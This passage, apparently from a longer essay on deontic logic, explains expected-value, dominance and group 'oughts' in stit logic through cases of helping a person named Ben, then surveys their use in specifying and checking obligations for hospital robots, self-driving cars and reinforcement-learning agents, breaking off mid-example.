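Expected value can account for both luck and ignorance if we calculate it with the helper's own probabilities. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) add a third "ought" on this basis, which they call doxastic, meaning related to belief.

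Each agent has a function that gives the probability of one set of moment-history pairs conditional on another. To find the expected value of one of Ana's choices, we multiply the value of each history in its epistemic clusters by the probability she gives that history, then add up the results. These probabilities are conditional on what she would know in making that choice. She doxastically ought to see to it that A if A holds throughout the clusters of every choice with the highest expected value.

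If Ana thinks that each box is equally likely to contain the medicine, giving either has an expected value of 5, so she ought to fetch the bottle, which is worth 9.9. If her alternative to guessing were instead a weaker remedy worth, say, 8, giving it would also be better than guessing. But she knows that giving the remedy isn't objectively optimal, because giving the box that holds the medicine would be better. She therefore objectively ought not to give the remedy but doxastically ought to give it, which is a strong reason not to treat the objective "ought" as advice.

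Ramírez Abarca and Broersen illustrate the logic with a hospital case based on the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly unless he has fasted for at least eight hours. He ate a full meal an hour before he arrived, but his chart contains a mistake, and the anaesthetist never finds out. She gives him the anaesthetic and he dies. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen assign a value of 1 to giving the anaesthetic on an empty stomach, 0 to withholding it and −1 to the patient's death.

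| "Ought" | What the anaesthetist ought to do |
|---|---|
| Objective | Withhold the anaesthetic |
| Subjective | Neither |
| Doxastic | Give the anaesthetic |

She knows about her doxastic duty but not about her objective one. They suggest that this is a good reason to excuse her, even though she caused the death.

The excuse depends heavily on the values. If p is the probability she gives to an empty stomach, the expected value of giving the anaesthetic is p − (1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 1/2. So with these values she ought to give it even if she is only 51% sure that it won't kill him. If death is worth −100 instead, she has to be more than 99% sure. In the logic, her belief also excuses her whether or not she had good grounds for it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe her belief as justified, but the semantics doesn't require it to be. Someone who is confident for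 no reason that Ben can swim would have no doxastic duty to throw him a rope if losing the rope made the outcome any worse.

The doxastic "ought" has the logic KD45, so duties are consistent and include their logical consequences, and adding a second doxastic "ought" in front of the first doesn't change what the agent ought to do. Like the subjective "ought", it implies that the agent can knowingly do what she ought to do, and that she knows it is her duty. It neither implies nor follows from either of the other two "oughts". The logic is decidable, and its axioms are complete for models that allow a separate value function for each of the three "oughts".

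The logic also represents how beliefs would change with new information. If the anaesthetist had learned that the patient had eaten, she would have been certain that the anaesthetic would kill him. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen leave it to future work to develop an "ought" that changes with such beliefs. Helpers would need one, because Ana's duty should change as soon as someone tells her which box to choose.

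What Ana ought to have done is also separate from how responsible she is for the result. *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca 2023) adopts Broersen's classification, in which someone is causally responsible for a result if they brought it about, informationally responsible if they also did so knowingly, and motivationally responsible if they also intended it. If Ana gives Ben the box of sugar pills by mistake, she may be causally responsible for his going without the medicine, but she isn't informationally or motivationally responsible.

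### What "can" should mean

Each of these "oughts" has its own version of "ought implies can". Van Berkel and Lyon identify ten readings of the principle in the philosophical literature, and we used a few of them earlier to compare people who could feed Ben. The table below applies all ten to Ana and the rope, showing whether "Ben gets out" and "Ana throws the rope" meet each requirement. We assume that the only ideal history is the one on which the throw succeeds.

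| If it ought to be for Ana that A, then ... | Requirement | Ben gets out | Ana throws the rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Logical possibility** | ¬⊗¬A | Yes | Yes |
| **Actual possibility** | ◇A | Yes | Yes |
| **Ability** | ◇[Ana cstit: A] | No | Yes |
| **Violability** | ◇¬A | Yes | Yes |
| **Refraining** | ◇[Ana cstit: ¬[Ana cstit: A]] | Yes | Yes |
| **Opportunity** | ◇A ∧ ◇¬A | Yes | Yes |
| **Ability and opportunity** | ◇[Ana cstit: A] ∧ ◇A ∧ ◇¬A | No | Yes |
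| **Control** | ◇[Ana cstit: A] ∧ ◇[Ana cstit: ¬A] | No | Yes |
| **Normative possibility** | ⊗◇A | Yes | Yes |
| **Normative ability** | ⊗◇[Ana cstit: A] | No | Yes |

"Ben gets out" fails on exactly the four readings that require Ana to be able to guarantee the result. Anyone who accepts one of them has to say that Ana's duty is to throw the rope, not to get Ben out.

Van Berkel and Lyon also work out what each reading requires of the models. For "ought" to imply actual possibility, at least one ideal history must exist, and every ideal history must be open at the present moment. For it to imply ability, Ana must also have at least one choice in which every history is ideal. Throwing the rope is not such a choice, because it includes both the history where she succeeds, which is ideal, and the one where she misses, which isn't.

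We can meet the condition by counting both histories as ideal. "Ben gets out" is then no longer obligatory, since it is false on one of them, but "Ana throws the rope" remains obligatory. In the logic of Horty's ⊙, if one history in a choice is ideal, every history in that choice is ideal, so ⊙ can express a duty to try but not a duty to succeed.

Of these readings, ability implies actual possibility, which implies logical possibility. Normative ability is independent of all three, so accepting that Ana ought to be able to guarantee Ben's rescue does not commit us to accepting that she can.

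The readings that require an obligation to be violable conflict with the basic logic, in which every tautology is obligatory, because nobody can violate a tautology. Van Berkel and Lyon therefore define a deliberative obligation as an obligation that A combined with the possibility that A is false. "Ought" then implies violability by definition, and they concede that some may consider this *ad hoc*. An obligation can also be violable with very little involvement from the agent. In their example, somebody ought to open a window, but a strong gust of wind may shut it.

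A duty to help has two parts, and each seems to need a different one of these readings. The part about Ana's conduct, that she throw the rope, requires both ability and opportunity, since it would be unfair to demand a throw she couldn't make and pointless to demand one she couldn't avoid. The part about the result, that Ben get out, requires only opportunity and is a personal obligation in McNamara's sense. If Ana throws and misses, this obligation remains unfulfilled through no fault of hers, and it gives her a reason to throw again.

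However, none of the ten readings requires that Ana know how to do what she ought to do. Van Berkel and Lyon mention know-how as one meaning of ability, but they formalise ability as having a choice that guarantees the result. Ana can, in that sense, give Ben his medicine, since she can hand him the left box. To guide her, a duty also has to satisfy the requirement ◇Know A from the subjective and doxastic "oughts". "Ben gets the medicine" doesn't satisfy it when the two boxes are unlabelled, but "Ana gives Ben one of the boxes" does.

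## When others could help too

Suppose Ana and Carl can each take Ben a meal tonight. One meal is enough, and neither knows what the other will do. The result is worth 9 if exactly one of them goes, 8 if both go (because one trip is wasted), and 0 if neither goes.

| | Carl helps | Carl doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana helps** | 8 | 9 |
| **Ana doesn't help** | 9 | 0 |

Ana does slightly better by staying at home if Carl helps, but far better by helping if he doesn't. Neither action dominates the other, so she has no duty to help, and by the same reasoning Carl has none either. They can both stay at home and let Ben go hungry without violating any dominance duty.

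In the earlier example of superfluous help, a second helper did not make the result worse, so Ana had a duty to help. Here the second helper's wasted trip makes the result worse by 1, and this is enough to cancel her duty, even though staying at home could make the result worse by 9. Comparing expected values would take the sizes of these losses into account. If Carl helps with probability q, helping has an expected value of 9 − q and staying at home has an expected value of 9q, so Ana ought to help as long as q is below 0.9.

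The Meinong-Chisholm analysis also fails to yield a duty for Ana to help. She helps on only one of the two best histories, so it is false that it ought to be that she helps. It ought to be that Ben gets a meal, but this doesn't give anyone a duty to bring him one.

### What the pair ought to do

In the chapter *Group Oughts*, Horty (2001) extends his account from single agents to groups. He orders a group's actions as we did for obligations in the interest of a group, except that each history again has a single value for everyone.

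Ana and Carl have four combined actions, and nobody else has a choice, so there is only one state. The two combinations worth 9 are optimal. The pair therefore ought to see to it that exactly one of them helps:

⊙[Ana and Carl cstit: exactly one of them helps]

So the pair ought to see to it that Ben gets a meal. Neither has this duty individually, although either could guarantee the meal by going.

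*The irreducibility of collective obligations* (Tamminga and Hindriks, 2019) shows that group duties and individual duties don't imply each other. It uses a simpler version of this logic, in which every outcome is either ideal or not. If only the outcomes worth 9 count as ideal, the pair in our case has a duty that neither member has. If the outcome worth 8 counts as ideal too, Ana has a duty that the pair lacks. Helping then dominates staying at home, so she ought to help, but the pair has no duty to see to it that she does, because it would be just as good for Carl to go alone. Both counterexamples come from Horty.

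However, a group's obligations can't contradict those of its members. If a group ought to see to it that A, none of its members ought to see to it that A is false.

### Judging Ana by what Carl does

Horty calls the theory behind ⊙ dominance act utilitarianism and contrasts it with an orthodox version. As Pigozzi and van der Torre explain, the orthodox version compares an agent's actions only in the agent's actual circumstances. Under this version, Ana's duty depends on what Carl does, so it can differ from one history to another.

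| What happens | Value | Orthodox duty of Ana | Orthodox duty of Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only Ana helps** | 9 | To help | Not to help |
| **Only Carl helps** | 9 | Not to help | To help |
| **Both help** | 8 | Not to help | Not to help |
| **Neither helps** | 0 | To help | To help |

If neither goes, both have done wrong, a result that ⊙ did not produce. But if Ana stays at home without thinking about Ben, whether she did wrong depends entirely on what Carl does. This is a case of moral luck, in which something outside a person's control affects how we judge their conduct.

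The orthodox "ought" is also useless as advice when people choose at the same time, because Ana would need to know what Carl is choosing. In the third row, each of them ought to have stayed at home, but if both had, Ben would have had nothing to eat.

Horty illustrates the contrast with two drivers who approach each other on a one-lane road. They avoid a collision only if exactly one of them swerves, and they have no time to communicate. After a crash in which neither swerved, one of them may say that he ought to have swerved. He is using the orthodox "ought", which applies in hindsight. Under the dominance "ought", which applies before the outcome is known, he was required neither to swerve nor to drive on. Horty concludes that the driver may regret his choice but that we can't blame him for it, since either choice could have led to a collision.

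In *Agency and Deontic Logic, by John F. Horty*, McNamara suggests that the distinction may explain why people waver about such cases. This is plausible for the drivers. But their excuse doesn't apply to Ana, because swerving and driving on were equally risky for them, whereas she risked Ben's dinner to avoid a wasted trip. Under ⊙, she has as full an excuse as the drivers, which is too generous.

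The two theories agree once Carl's choice is settled. If Ana can see that he has stayed at home, only one state remains, in which helping is worth 9 and not helping is worth 0, so she has a dominance duty to help. A helper who can wait to see what the other does therefore has a clear duty, but the problem returns if both wait for each other.

McNamara also reports that Horty takes up a question made famous by Donald Regan, whether a group satisfies utilitarianism whenever all its members do. On the dominance version the answer is no, since Ana and Carl can both act optimally and leave Ben with nothing. On the orthodox version the answer in their case is yes, because both act rightly only when exactly one of them helps.

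That doesn't hold in general. If Bentzen's two friends both stay at home instead of going into town, each has done the best thing given what the other did, but together they could have done better.

### Relying on others to avoid dominated choices

Ana could do more if she could predict what Carl will do. Bentzen develops a way to predict this without probabilities. We delete every agent's dominated actions, then delete any actions that are dominated in what remains, and repeat until none are left. An agent's duties then depend on which of their actions remain.

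His example is a doctor who has to fetch medicine from town, with or without the help of a guide. They can't communicate.

| | Guide comes | Guide stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor walks** | 5 | 4 |
| **Doctor goes by boat** | 6 | 3 |
| **Doctor stays at home** | 1 | 2 |

At first the guide has no duty to come, because he would waste his time if the doctor stayed at home. But walking is a better choice for the doctor than staying at home whatever the guide does, so we delete her third option, staying at home. Coming is now the better choice for the guide in both remaining rows, so we delete his option of staying at home too. The doctor trusts the guide to expect that she won't stay at home, and therefore to come. That leaves her with 5 for walking and 6 for the boat, so she ought to go by boat.

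Horty's ⊙ corresponds to a single round of deletion. Bentzen proves that further rounds can add duties but never cancel any, and that nothing more changes after finitely many rounds. He deletes all the dominated actions in a round at once, because if he deleted them one at a time, the duties could depend on the order.

The method makes no difference for Ana and Carl, since neither has a dominated action to delete. It does make a difference when one of them is clearly the better helper. Suppose Ana is a poor cook, so the result is worth only 5 if she goes alone. Carl then ought to go, because going is worth 8 instead of 5 if Ana goes too, and 9 instead of 0 if she doesn't. If Ana can count on him to go, she ought to stay at home, and Ben gets the best result.

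But she takes a risk by doing so. Bentzen borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea that trust involves risking more than one stands to gain. Ana stands to gain 1 by staying at home, and if Carl lets her down, Ben loses 5. In terms of expected value, she should stay at home only if she is more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure of Carl. In Bentzen's account, whether people are justified in trusting each other depends on the context. He also makes the strong assumption, for two people who can't talk, that everyone knows what is at stake, agrees on the values and knows this about the others.

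The method also answers part of McNamara's objection that dominance gives him no duty to drive to his appointment, because another driver might run a red light. If running the light is never better and may kill somebody, it is a dominated choice. Once we delete it, driving to the appointment is better than staying at home. But if we count the few seconds that the other driver would save at an empty junction, running the light is no longer dominated and the duty disappears again. The method also can't remove risks that nobody chooses, such as a gust of wind, because it deletes only choices.

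Bentzen suggests extending the theory to people who trust a group, though he leaves this for later work. The extension would help the two friends, who have a single best outcome, but not Ana and Carl, who have two equally good ones. If Ana lived a little nearer, so that her going alone was worth 9.1, she and Carl would have only one best outcome. The sensitivity to small differences that repeatedly removed Ana's latitude in earlier examples would be useful here, because it would determine which of them should go.

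### Making a plan

Ana and Carl could also agree on who goes. Tamminga and Hindriks use such agreements to distinguish two kinds of obligation. An individual obligation, represented by ⊙, is one that Ana should fulfil regardless of what her groups ought to do. A member obligation is one that she should fulfil to help ensure that her group does its duty. Member obligations depend on a plan that all the members have adopted and that consists of one or more of the group's optimal actions.

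Suppose they agree that Ana will go and Carl will stay at home. Ana now has a member obligation to go. If she stays at home, she breaks this obligation but still fulfils her individual obligations, because staying at home is one of her optimal actions.

The two kinds of obligation can even conflict. Suppose a second helper would not make the outcome worse, so that Ana and Carl each individually ought to help. If they then agree that Ana will go alone, Carl has an individual obligation to go and a member obligation to stay at home. Tamminga and Hindriks think either obligation may outweigh the other.

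"Exactly one of us should help" correctly states Ana and Carl's duty as a pair, but it doesn't work as a plan for fulfilling it. If they agree only that one of them will go, both can stay at home, and each will still be playing a part in one of the two combinations they agreed on. A good plan has to be closed, which means that any mix of the members' parts is also in the plan. In this case, the only closed plans name the person who goes.

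This distinction is central to the dispute between individualists, who think a collective's obligations reduce to those of its members, and collectivists, who deny this. Tamminga and Hindriks grant individualists that a group is only a set of people, but argue that statements about the group's obligations aren't equivalent to statements about its individual members.

Member obligations are obligations of individuals, so an individualist might reply that the reduction succeeds. Tamminga and Hindriks answer that we can't say what Ana's member obligation is without mentioning the pair's duty, which comes first. Fulfilling the member obligations also isn't equivalent to fulfilling the pair's duty. If the plan is for Ana to go, but Carl goes and she stays at home, both have broken their member obligations even though the pair has done its duty.

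The individualist could better reply that ⊙ requires too little of individuals. If Ana and Carl are each only 50% sure that the other will go, maximizing expected value requires both to go, and Ben gets his meal. This avoids the worst result, but it doesn't close the gap between the pair's duty and its members' duties, because both members now do their individual duty and the pair still fails to see to it that exactly one of them helps.

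It is less clear that every group "ought" is an obligation in the full sense. Tamminga and Hindriks count any random collection of people as a group, so two strangers who have never heard of each other can have a collective obligation. The philosopher Virginia Held defended a similar view in 1970, using the case of five passengers in a subway car who watch someone being strangled. But her passengers can see one another and could organise themselves. For people who can't do this, the formula may express only what it would be best for them to do together.

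### Beneficence as a duty of groups

S. Andrew Schroeder (2013), in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, uses group obligations to explain why beneficence leaves people latitude. (He is not the Schroeder who wrote about Luckless Larry.) He thinks that an adequate account of imperfect duties has to meet three criteria:

- **Specification:** It identifies precisely what the agent must do.
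- **Latitude:** It makes the duty to aid distant people in need less onerous than the duty to rescue a child drowning in front of us, and allows some discretion.
- **Imperfection:** It distinguishes imperfect duties from perfect ones in a way that explains why people can often do more than an imperfect duty requires, and why doing more often has moral value.

The latitude formula for food and money is what Schroeder calls a disjunctive view, on which an imperfect duty is a duty to do one of several things. He repeats Michael Stocker's objection that such views make every duty imperfect, since even a debtor can choose how to pay. The formula correctly describes a choice of means, but it doesn't meet the third criterion because it fits debts as well as beneficence.

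Schroeder instead assigns the duty to a group. On this view, society has a precise duty to feed all the hungry. An individual who does part of someone else's share does more than is required, and this has moral value because it helps to fulfil the group's duty.

Jonathan Cohen and Liam Murphy had already proposed that each person need only do a share of what the group owes, however little others do. Schroeder objects with a case from James Rachels. Megan and Nick pass a pond in which two children are drowning. Megan saves one, and Nick walks on. On the fair-share view, Megan may leave the second child to drown. Cohen and Murphy accept this consequence, but Schroeder finds it unacceptable.

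We don't ordinarily divide a group's responsibility so neatly either. In another of his examples, the piano trio of Alice, Bob and Carol has promised to paint David's house in return for rehearsing there. Alice falls ill, and David comes home to a house that is two-thirds painted. Bob and Carol can't satisfy him by pointing out that each of them painted a third, because all three owe him a painted house.

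According to Schroeder, a group with a duty needs a plan, and a back-up plan in case some members don't do their part. He argues that we can't always work out a group's plan from what its members individually think, so there may be no fact about what the plan is until the group has gone through some process of deciding. When Nick walks on, only one back-up plan is reasonable, because only Megan can reach the second child, so she must save that child. With famine relief there are many reasonable back-up plans, such as incentives, taxes or larger gifts from those who already give. Society hasn't chosen among them, and some would require little more of Megan, so she has no duty to give away most of her income.

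Our case models part of this. The pair has a precise duty, which it can fulfil in two equally good ways, but neither Ana nor Carl individually has a duty to help. Once Carl has definitely stayed at home, Ana is in Megan's position, and under ⊙ she has a duty to help.

But the logic gives Ana latitude for a different reason. For Schroeder, she is free because the pair hasn't settled on a plan, whereas under ⊙ she is free because neither of her actions dominates the other. If a second helper makes the outcome no worse, ⊙ requires her to help even though the pair still has no plan. If her going alone is worth 9.1 and we count only the best plan as reasonable, Schroeder's account requires her to go, but ⊙ still leaves her free.

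The logic also allows her too much freedom. In our case, she may do nothing, because one of the two best plans requires nothing of her. Schroeder suspects that any reasonable plan for famine relief would require most people in affluent countries to give far more than they do now.

Schroeder acknowledges that his account has limits. He doesn't argue that any group has a duty of beneficence. If need alone creates a duty to help, individuals have that duty as well as groups, and they lose the latitude. The proposal works better if groups owe help because they contributed to the hardship or agreed to relieve it. His account also doesn't fit gratitude or mercy, which philosophers usually count among the imperfect duties, although he doubts that these are duties at all.

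### A fair share

Neither the group "ought" nor the definition of a plan determines what share of the burden is fair. Suppose Ben needs 20 euros, and Ana and Carl can each give 0, 10 or 20. The result is worth 9 if they give exactly 20 in total, 8 if they give more and 0 if they give less. The pair has three optimal combinations: each gives 10, Ana pays everything, or Carl pays everything. Each combination is a closed plan by itself, so a plan under which Ana always pays everything is as acceptable as any other.

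We could build fairness into the values by making the equal split worth 10. The pair then ought to see to it that each gives 10, and if they adopt this as their plan, each has a member obligation to give 10. But Ana still has no individual duty to give anything. Giving 10 is best if Carl gives 10, giving 20 is best if he gives nothing, and giving nothing is best if he gives 20.

An equal split may not be fair anyway, for instance if Carl earns ten times as much as Ana. In Schroeder's example of an unreasonable plan, a majority votes to make a small middle-class minority pay for the whole police force. The plan might raise enough money, but it would be unfair even if the group adopted it properly. He leaves it to political philosophers to say which divisions are reasonable, a question they have to answer for taxes in any case.

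He does think that members of a group with no adequate plan have a duty to help it organise itself. On a small scale, this means Ana should telephone Carl. If a call is certain to produce an agreement that both will keep, calling leads only to results worth 9, while not calling may lead to 9, 8 or 0. Calling is therefore the dominant choice, and under ⊙ Ana ought to do it. But if making the call reduces the value of the result by even 0.1, she no longer has this duty, because she and Carl might have reached 9 without talking.

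## Robots and vehicles given obligations in stit logic

Engineers have used Horty's logic to state and check what machines ought to do. The earliest example involves two carers who act independently, as in the case of Ana and Carl's meal for Ben.

### Two robots in intensive care

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that robots should perform only actions that are provably permissible in a deontic logic chosen by people. They wanted an operator for what an agent ought to do and explicitly rejected the Meinong-Chisholm reading, so they used Horty's ⊙, which Murakami had recently axiomatized. Arkoudas and Bringsjord had already programmed the paper's example in 2005.

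The story is set in 2020, which was well in the future when it was written. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, who should gradually come off it as she recovers. Robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain, who needs a very expensive drug. R1 could end the life support without authorization to provide organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money.

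Bringsjord and colleagues rank the four possible outcomes with plus signs, minus signs and exclamation marks. The numbers below record only the order.

| | R2 gives the drug on time | R2 delays the drug |
|---|---|---|
| **R1 maintains life support** | 3 | 2 |
| **R1 ends life support** | 1 | 0 |

For each of four candidate ethical codes, a theorem prover checks whether the best outcome follows from the assumption that the code is in force.

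| Code | Duty of R1 | Duty of R2 | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **J** | End life support | None stated | No |
| **J\*** | End life support | Delay the drug | No |
| **O** | None stated | Don't delay the drug | No |
| **O\*** | Don't end life support | Don't delay the drug | Yes |

Only O\*, which protects both patients, yields the best outcome. The "no" for O means that the best outcome can't be proved, because O leaves open whether R1 does the right thing.

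These proofs need a further premise, since a robot could have a duty and ignore it. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet all their "stringent" obligations, where an obligation is stringent if the robot ought to see to it that it has that obligation:

⊙[R cstit: ⊙[R cstit: A]] → [R cstit: A]

Bringsjord and colleagues consider stringent obligations more demanding than ordinary ones. In Horty's semantics the two are equivalent, because an agent's duties are settled and every agent ought to see to whatever is settled. The premise therefore means that the robots do everything they ought to do. Bringsjord and colleagues compare it to the modal logic theorem that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. But the premise can't be a theorem of Horty's logic, where agents can break their duties, so whoever builds the robots has to make it true.

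### What the hospital example leaves out

The codes state the robots' duties as premises and do not derive them from the value of the outcomes. However, the ranking of outcomes alone is enough to derive both robots' duties in O\* by dominance. Maintaining life support is better than ending it whatever R2 does (3 against 1, and 2 against 0), and giving the drug is better than delaying it whatever R1 does (3 against 2, and 1 against 0).

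Bringsjord and colleagues didn't use dominance because they wanted hospitals to be able to adopt any ethical theory, including one that doesn't judge actions by their outcomes. As a result, the example doesn't use the ordering of actions, which is Horty's main contribution. An "ought" for each robot defined without this ordering would give the same four answers.

The example also gives little insight into duties to help. R1 has a duty not to kill its patient. R2 does have a duty to help, but there is only one drug, so it cannot choose how to help.

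Suppose R2 could relieve the pain with either the drug (D) or a nerve block (N), and both are acceptable. The code would then need the duty ⊙[R2 cstit: D ∨ N] and the two permissions from the latitude formula, one for each treatment without the other. The best outcome would have to depend on R2 seeing to D ∨ N, since the premise that robots meet their obligations wouldn't imply that R2 sees to D or that it sees to N. A proof would still show that the patient gets relief, but not which treatment to give, so R2 would need some way to pick one. Bringsjord and colleagues want a robot to stop and consult people when automated reasoning produces no verdict. If the designers counted a tie as no verdict, the patient would stay in pain while the staff chose between two acceptable treatments. To derive the duty from values instead, we would have to make the two treatments equally good or incomparable.

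### Traffic rules as obligations

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply Horty's theory, under the name dominance act utilitarianism, to self-driving cars. They examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of six rules from Intel's Mobileye division that would supposedly prevent all accidents if every car followed them. They formalize four of the rules and set aside the other two as too vague. One of those two, which requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, is the closest of the six to a duty to help.

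The rule against hitting another car from behind seems simple to formalize, but sometimes a collision is already unavoidable, and no design can then satisfy the rule. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore require only that the car refrain from hitting anyone, with φ for "the car hits someone from behind":

⊙[car cstit: ¬[car dstit: φ]]

If the collision is settled, the car can't d-see to it, so the requirement holds trivially.

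The rule that right-of-way is "given, not taken" led them to a theorem that is also useful for duties to help:

(⊙[Ana cstit: A ∨ B] ∧ □¬A) → ⊙[Ana cstit: B]

A duty that can be fulfilled in several ways doesn't lapse when one of them becomes impossible. If every optimal action guarantees A ∨ B and A is false on every history, then every optimal action guarantees B. For example, if Ana ought to bring food or give money, and she can't bring food because the shops have shut, then she ought to give money.

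The theorem causes trouble for cars. We might formalize the rule as a duty to see to it that either the car doesn't proceed or everybody else has given way. If the car skids into a junction, it can't avoid proceeding, so it ought to see to it that everybody else gives way, which no car can guarantee while other drivers are free to refuse.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas split the rule into two duties. The cars as a group ought to see to it that one of them has the right-of-way, and each car ought to see to it that it doesn't proceed without the right-of-way. The group's duty doesn't specify which car goes first, much as Ana and Carl's duty doesn't specify who takes Ben his meal. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave the question of what the group's duty implies for each car to later work.

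They also criticize the principle that a car is responsible only for avoiding accidents between itself and other cars. A driver who brakes repeatedly may make the car behind do the same, so that a third car runs into it. According to Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, Mobileye's principle allows a car to refrain from refraining from seeing to such an accident. In stit logic, refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to doing it:

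[car dstit: ¬[car dstit: ¬[car dstit: φ]]] ↔ [car dstit: φ]

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that the rules allow cars to facilitate accidents between others. Their criticism seems fair, but the formula is too strong for their example. Braking doesn't guarantee a crash, because the drivers behind might react well. So the braking car hasn't seen to the accident, just as McNamara's gunman didn't see to the hit. A prohibition in these terms would therefore miss most of the careless driving they have in mind.

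Another of their examples shows how many obligations a machine can acquire. A car can stay behind a slower one or overtake it by moving into the oncoming lane. It ought to stay behind, and if it overtakes anyway, it ought to get back into its lane within two time steps. But if staying behind also guarantees something about the motor's energy use, the car ought to see to that as well. Similarly, if every way Ana can help Ben involves driving to his flat, she ought to see to it that she burns petrol. These extra obligations are harmless in Ana's case, but an engineer who wants a list of a robot's duties will have to sort through them.

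### Checking a car's obligations

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas start from a "stit automaton", because designers don't usually describe a car as a tree of histories. The automaton has finitely many states, and each action available in a state can lead to one or more further states. Every step has a weight. Each run of the automaton is a history, and a function computes its value from the weights of its steps. For example, if the weight is the time left before a collision and the value is the shortest such time on the whole run, the best histories are those where this shortest time is longest.

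To check whether the car ought, at the start, to see to it that A, their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each possible first action, compute the lowest and highest value of any run that begins with it.
2. Discard an action if its highest value is below the lowest value of some other action.
3. For each remaining action, use an ordinary model checker for temporal logic to test whether A holds on every run that begins with it.

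If A passes the test for every remaining action, the car has the obligation. Apart from the time needed to find the lowest and highest values, the running time is proportional to the size of the automaton and to the number of first actions. It is exponential in the length of A, which makes long formulas a greater problem than large automata.

The algorithm compares the highest and lowest values of actions, which is the direct test that Horty avoided. So in the example where Carl is generous or stingy, it keeps both actions and doesn't find that Ana ought to bring food. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas claim that their algorithm finds exactly the obligations of the dominance account. Ties aside, this is true when there is only one state. When other agents also have choices, as other drivers do, the algorithm may miss obligations. It never adds any that the dominance account lacks, because an action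 that it discards is worse than some other action in every state.

### Learning from rewards

This line of work has since moved to reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses numerical rewards to learn a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) replaces the stit automaton with a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to further states with known probabilities and the agent collects rewards.

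They also replace dominance with expected value, using a logic they introduced in 2022. Obligations can now depend on the whole policy instead of the first action, as in Horty's account of strategies. The new method supersedes the 2020 algorithm for agents of this kind, but the criticisms of Mobileye's rules did not depend on that algorithm.

The formulas can now include probabilities, which helps with duties to do something that may fail. When Ana throws Ben a rope that reaches him with probability 0.99, she can't see to it that he gets out of the river. But she can see to it that he gets out with probability at least 0.99, and if she would lose only the rope by missing, she ought to. This expresses the aim of her throw, which ⊙ could not express.

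Latitude in how to help is harder to preserve. Expected values are numbers, so any two actions are comparable, and one is better unless their values are equal. Ana could choose between food and money only if they had the same expected value. Even then, the 2024 algorithm breaks ties to get a single optimal policy. If it selected food, it would report that Ana ought to bring food, although money would be just as good. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do this for simplicity and point out that the algorithm could test all the optimal policies instead. That version is better for a duty to help that leaves the means open.

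The algorithm handles fairly large models. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested it on a model of a cart that balances a pole, which they obtained from recorded runs of the system. The model had 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, and checking an obligation took about 20 to 25 seconds on an ordinary computer. An agent built on a language model would need a similar simplified model before anyone could check its obligations this way, and the answers would be only as reliable as the simplification.

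### An obligation from outside

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also change policies so that they satisfy an obligation. In their main example, a drone carries hazardous biological material to a hospital in high winds, and only 70% of its moves go as intended. It gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 everywhere else. The policy with the highest expected reward, 142, almost never avoids a children's playground on the way. The designers want the drone to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75.

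The most successful method adjusts the policy in small steps. Each step raises the probability of avoiding the playground if that probability is too low, and raises the expected reward otherwise. The drone ends up avoiding the playground about 75% of the time, with an expected reward of almost 120.

According to the logic, though, the drone has no obligation to avoid the playground. It ought to do what its optimal policy guarantees, and that policy takes it over the playground. The designers added the obligation to avoid it from outside the logic.

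Makarova and Abbas (2025) discuss this problem in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. We could suppose that the agent satisfies the obligation by maximizing a second, hidden reward function. But to know which histories this function should reward, we may first need a formula that describes the right conduct. Makarova and Abbas admit that the hidden function then seems unnecessary, which conflicts with the basic idea that obligations in stit logic come from values. The duties are again premises, as they were in the hospital case.

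Their own algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the obligation. It then changes the action in one state at a time, and only if the change increases the expected reward and keeps the probability of satisfying the obligation high enough. It stops when no single change would help. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it could require several changes at once, so Makarova and Abbas add random changes. On a model with only six states, the algorithm with its best setting found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs for the more complicated of two kinds of obligation.

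Makarova and Abbas's motivating example is a home-care robot that reminds an elderly person to take her medicine, helps her in and out of the shower and makes a simple breakfast. The reward function covers all of this help and gives a higher reward for finishing sooner. The obligations concern how the robot helps. It must respect her privacy, and on most days it should make breakfast after the shower. It is also permitted to let her linger over her coffee.

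So neither the drone nor the home-care robot has a duty to help. Helping is the goal, and the obligations restrict how the machine pursues it. If the home-care robot earned more by doing something other than helping, it could neglect the person without breaking any obligation. The nearest thing to a duty to help is an example in the 2024 paper, where an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it isn't full, ought to see to it that an order is placed.

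This would be easy to change. The designers could make it an obligation that the person gets her medicine with probability at least 0.95, say, and leave the reward to cover any further help. The obligation would set what the robot must do, and the reward would be higher for more help. This division resembles McNamara's distinction between "must" and "ought". But a robot that maximizes its reward would always give as much further help as it can, even though the obligation permits it to do less.

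### Proofs and counter-models

The algorithms for cars and drones answer questions about one particular model, while a theorem prover checks whether a conclusion follows from given premises in every model. The 2005 hospital program could check proofs in Horty's logic, but it had no search procedure guaranteed to stop.

Van Berkel and Lyon provide systems of rules, called sequent calculi, for the stit logics that correspond to their ten readings of "ought implies can". Lyon's thesis, *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications*, turns calculi of this kind into procedures that search for proofs. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, present such a procedure for the dominance ought. Given any formula, it returns either a proof or a counter-model, a situation in which the formula is false. It always stops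 because it detects when the search is repeating itself.

The search starts from the formula and works backwards. Suppose we ask whether a duty to give food or money implies a duty to give food:

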